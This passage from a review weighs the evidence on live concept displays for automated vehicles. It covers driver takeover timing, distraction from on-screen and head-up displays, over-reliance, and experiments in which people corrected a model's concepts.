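All three indirect effects are statistically significant, and none of the direct effects is. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the displays improved takeover mainly through awareness. But the direct effects are very uncertain. For perception cues, the plausible range is −0.68 to 0.70, so a harmful direct effect could cancel the whole benefit. For intent cues, the best estimate is that a harmful direct effect did cancel the whole benefit.

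The evidence that awareness affects takeover is also weaker than the evidence that the display affects awareness. The researchers decided who saw which display, but they couldn't assign awareness. Drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will naturally report having been aware of the situation. Wang and colleagues mention this problem among their limitations. They also describe awareness as higher at night in their discussion, although their results show it was 0.25 points lower.

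Even if awareness does cause earlier takeovers, the effect was small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with taking over 0.16 seconds earlier. At that rate, the 0.61 points added by perception cues would make takeovers about 0.1 seconds earlier, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.3 metres.

A takeover in this experiment also did not have to prevent a crash, because the simulation paused once the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, or about 15 metres at 50 km/h, and a full emergency stop from that speed on a dry road takes about 12 metres. A driver who braked gently, or who needed another half second to press harder, could still have hit the pedestrian.

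### Reading time

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed research on how long drivers need to resume control after the car asks them to. They cite an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In road data from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, probably because many of those drivers were trained and watching the road. Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average, since some drivers take much longer.

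At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 16 metres in 1.14 seconds. Both times are measured from an alarm, but a concept display doesn't provide one, so the driver has to notice that a score has changed. Each second spent reading it adds another 14 metres. A live concept display is therefore a poor way to warn of a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. It could be more useful when trouble develops slowly, for example if a score shows, ten seconds before a junction, that the planner has not detected a stationary queue.

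### Looking at the display instead of the road

Reading a display also takes the driver's eyes off the road, and automation seems to make people look away for longer. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports that drivers' glances at a central touchscreen were on average 20% longer with cruise control and lane centring on than in manual driving. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (2023) cites several studies with similar results, but one that found no difference in how long drivers looked away.

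How much a display distracts drivers depends on how much there is to look at. *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (2025) compared several displays of traffic beyond the driver's view. A video display drew longer looks than the others and reduced the time drivers spent watching the road ahead. A simple braking display did not detectably increase time spent looking at the display area. By analogy, a single message such as "stopped vehicle" should distract less than ten changing percentages.

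Projecting information onto the windscreen keeps the driver facing forwards, but it can still distract them from the road. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) notes that switching attention between the graphics and the road takes mental effort, even when both appear at the same distance, so people can miss something directly in front of them. It also cites two studies in which boxes around hazards made such misses less likely. This benefit depends on the car having detected the hazard. In a silent failure, the boxes may highlight other objects but not the pedestrian the driver needs to see.

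*Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) argues for highlighting only selected objects, particularly hazards that drivers tend to overlook. A concept display could apply the same principle by staying blank until the planner's concepts conflict with what the perception system detects. Drivers would have less to read, but they would have to trust the car to detect its own mistakes.

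### Over-reliance

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, intent cues raised trust in a car that failed six times in one drive, but did not detectably improve takeovers. A smooth green line may make the car look competent even when the line leads through a pedestrian. Drivers did not take over detectably less often either, so the result doesn't prove that the line made them complacent. Perception cues alone gave the highest awareness, but a company that judged the displays by trust would have chosen the combined one.

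The frequent failures also make the experiment a poor guide to complacency. Participants had practised with a silent failure and then met one every few minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. On the road, a driver might see thousands of correct boxes before one is missing. Gaspar and colleagues cite research in which some drivers of a highly automated car looked at an object in the road several seconds before the car hit it and still didn't respond. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

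### Showing and correcting concepts

Bogani and colleagues tested more directly whether concepts improve decisions, in their two experiments with 705 people recruited online. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model's answer was right for eight of them. Some people were shown six concepts, such as "time pressure" for an email or "striped chest" for a bird.

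| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People were more accurate with the model's help, but showing them its concepts as well as its answer did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task. With the model's help, people did only slightly better than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time. In the email task, the concepts reduced over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. In the bird task, the concepts made no significant difference when the model was wrong.

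People who could change concepts mostly used the option sensibly. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They were right 88% of the time when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. With the emails, where the concepts were harder to judge, changing them made no detectable difference.

About a third of the participants never changed a concept. Among the rest, accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because people who bother to check concepts may already be more careful. Bogani and colleagues note that excluding such participants did not produce a similar gain with the emails.

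Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, people who could see but not change the concepts seemed to do this more often when more of the concepts were wrong. The effect on its own could easily have been due to chance, but it differed significantly from the result for people who could correct the concepts. If the effect is real, false alarms on a driving display could lead people to override a planner that is driving well.

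### What carries over to driving

A driver can't switch off the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" and wait to see whether the planner's decision changes. The version closest to driving is therefore the one in which people could see the concepts but not change them, and it did not significantly beat showing the model's answer alone. Even that version differed from driving, because people examined a still photograph or a fixed text and a mistake did not put anyone in danger. The model was also wrong on one item in five, often enough to make checking worthwhile, whereas a safety driver may go hours without a planning error that matters.

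The results apply better to engineers who review recordings. They can stop the recording, correct a concept score and recompute the planner's choice, much as participants did with the sparrows. However, Bogani and colleagues trained concept detection separately from the final decision, so correcting a concept changed little else. CW-Net trains the two together, and correcting a score could also erase other information it carries.

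Concept displays may help drivers most before the critical moment. The strong group in the cruise-control study had learned the system's limits beforehand, so they had nothing extra to read when the motorcycle appeared. The driver in CW-Net's cyclist tests also became more careful over several runs, rather than by reacting instantly to one score.

If engineers use concept scores to discover that a planner ignores cyclists, they can tell every safety driver before the next shift. This warning doesn't take the driver's attention off the road, and it can include what the backup system does. It can't cover faults that nobody has found yet, but a live display might still give the driver the first sign of those.
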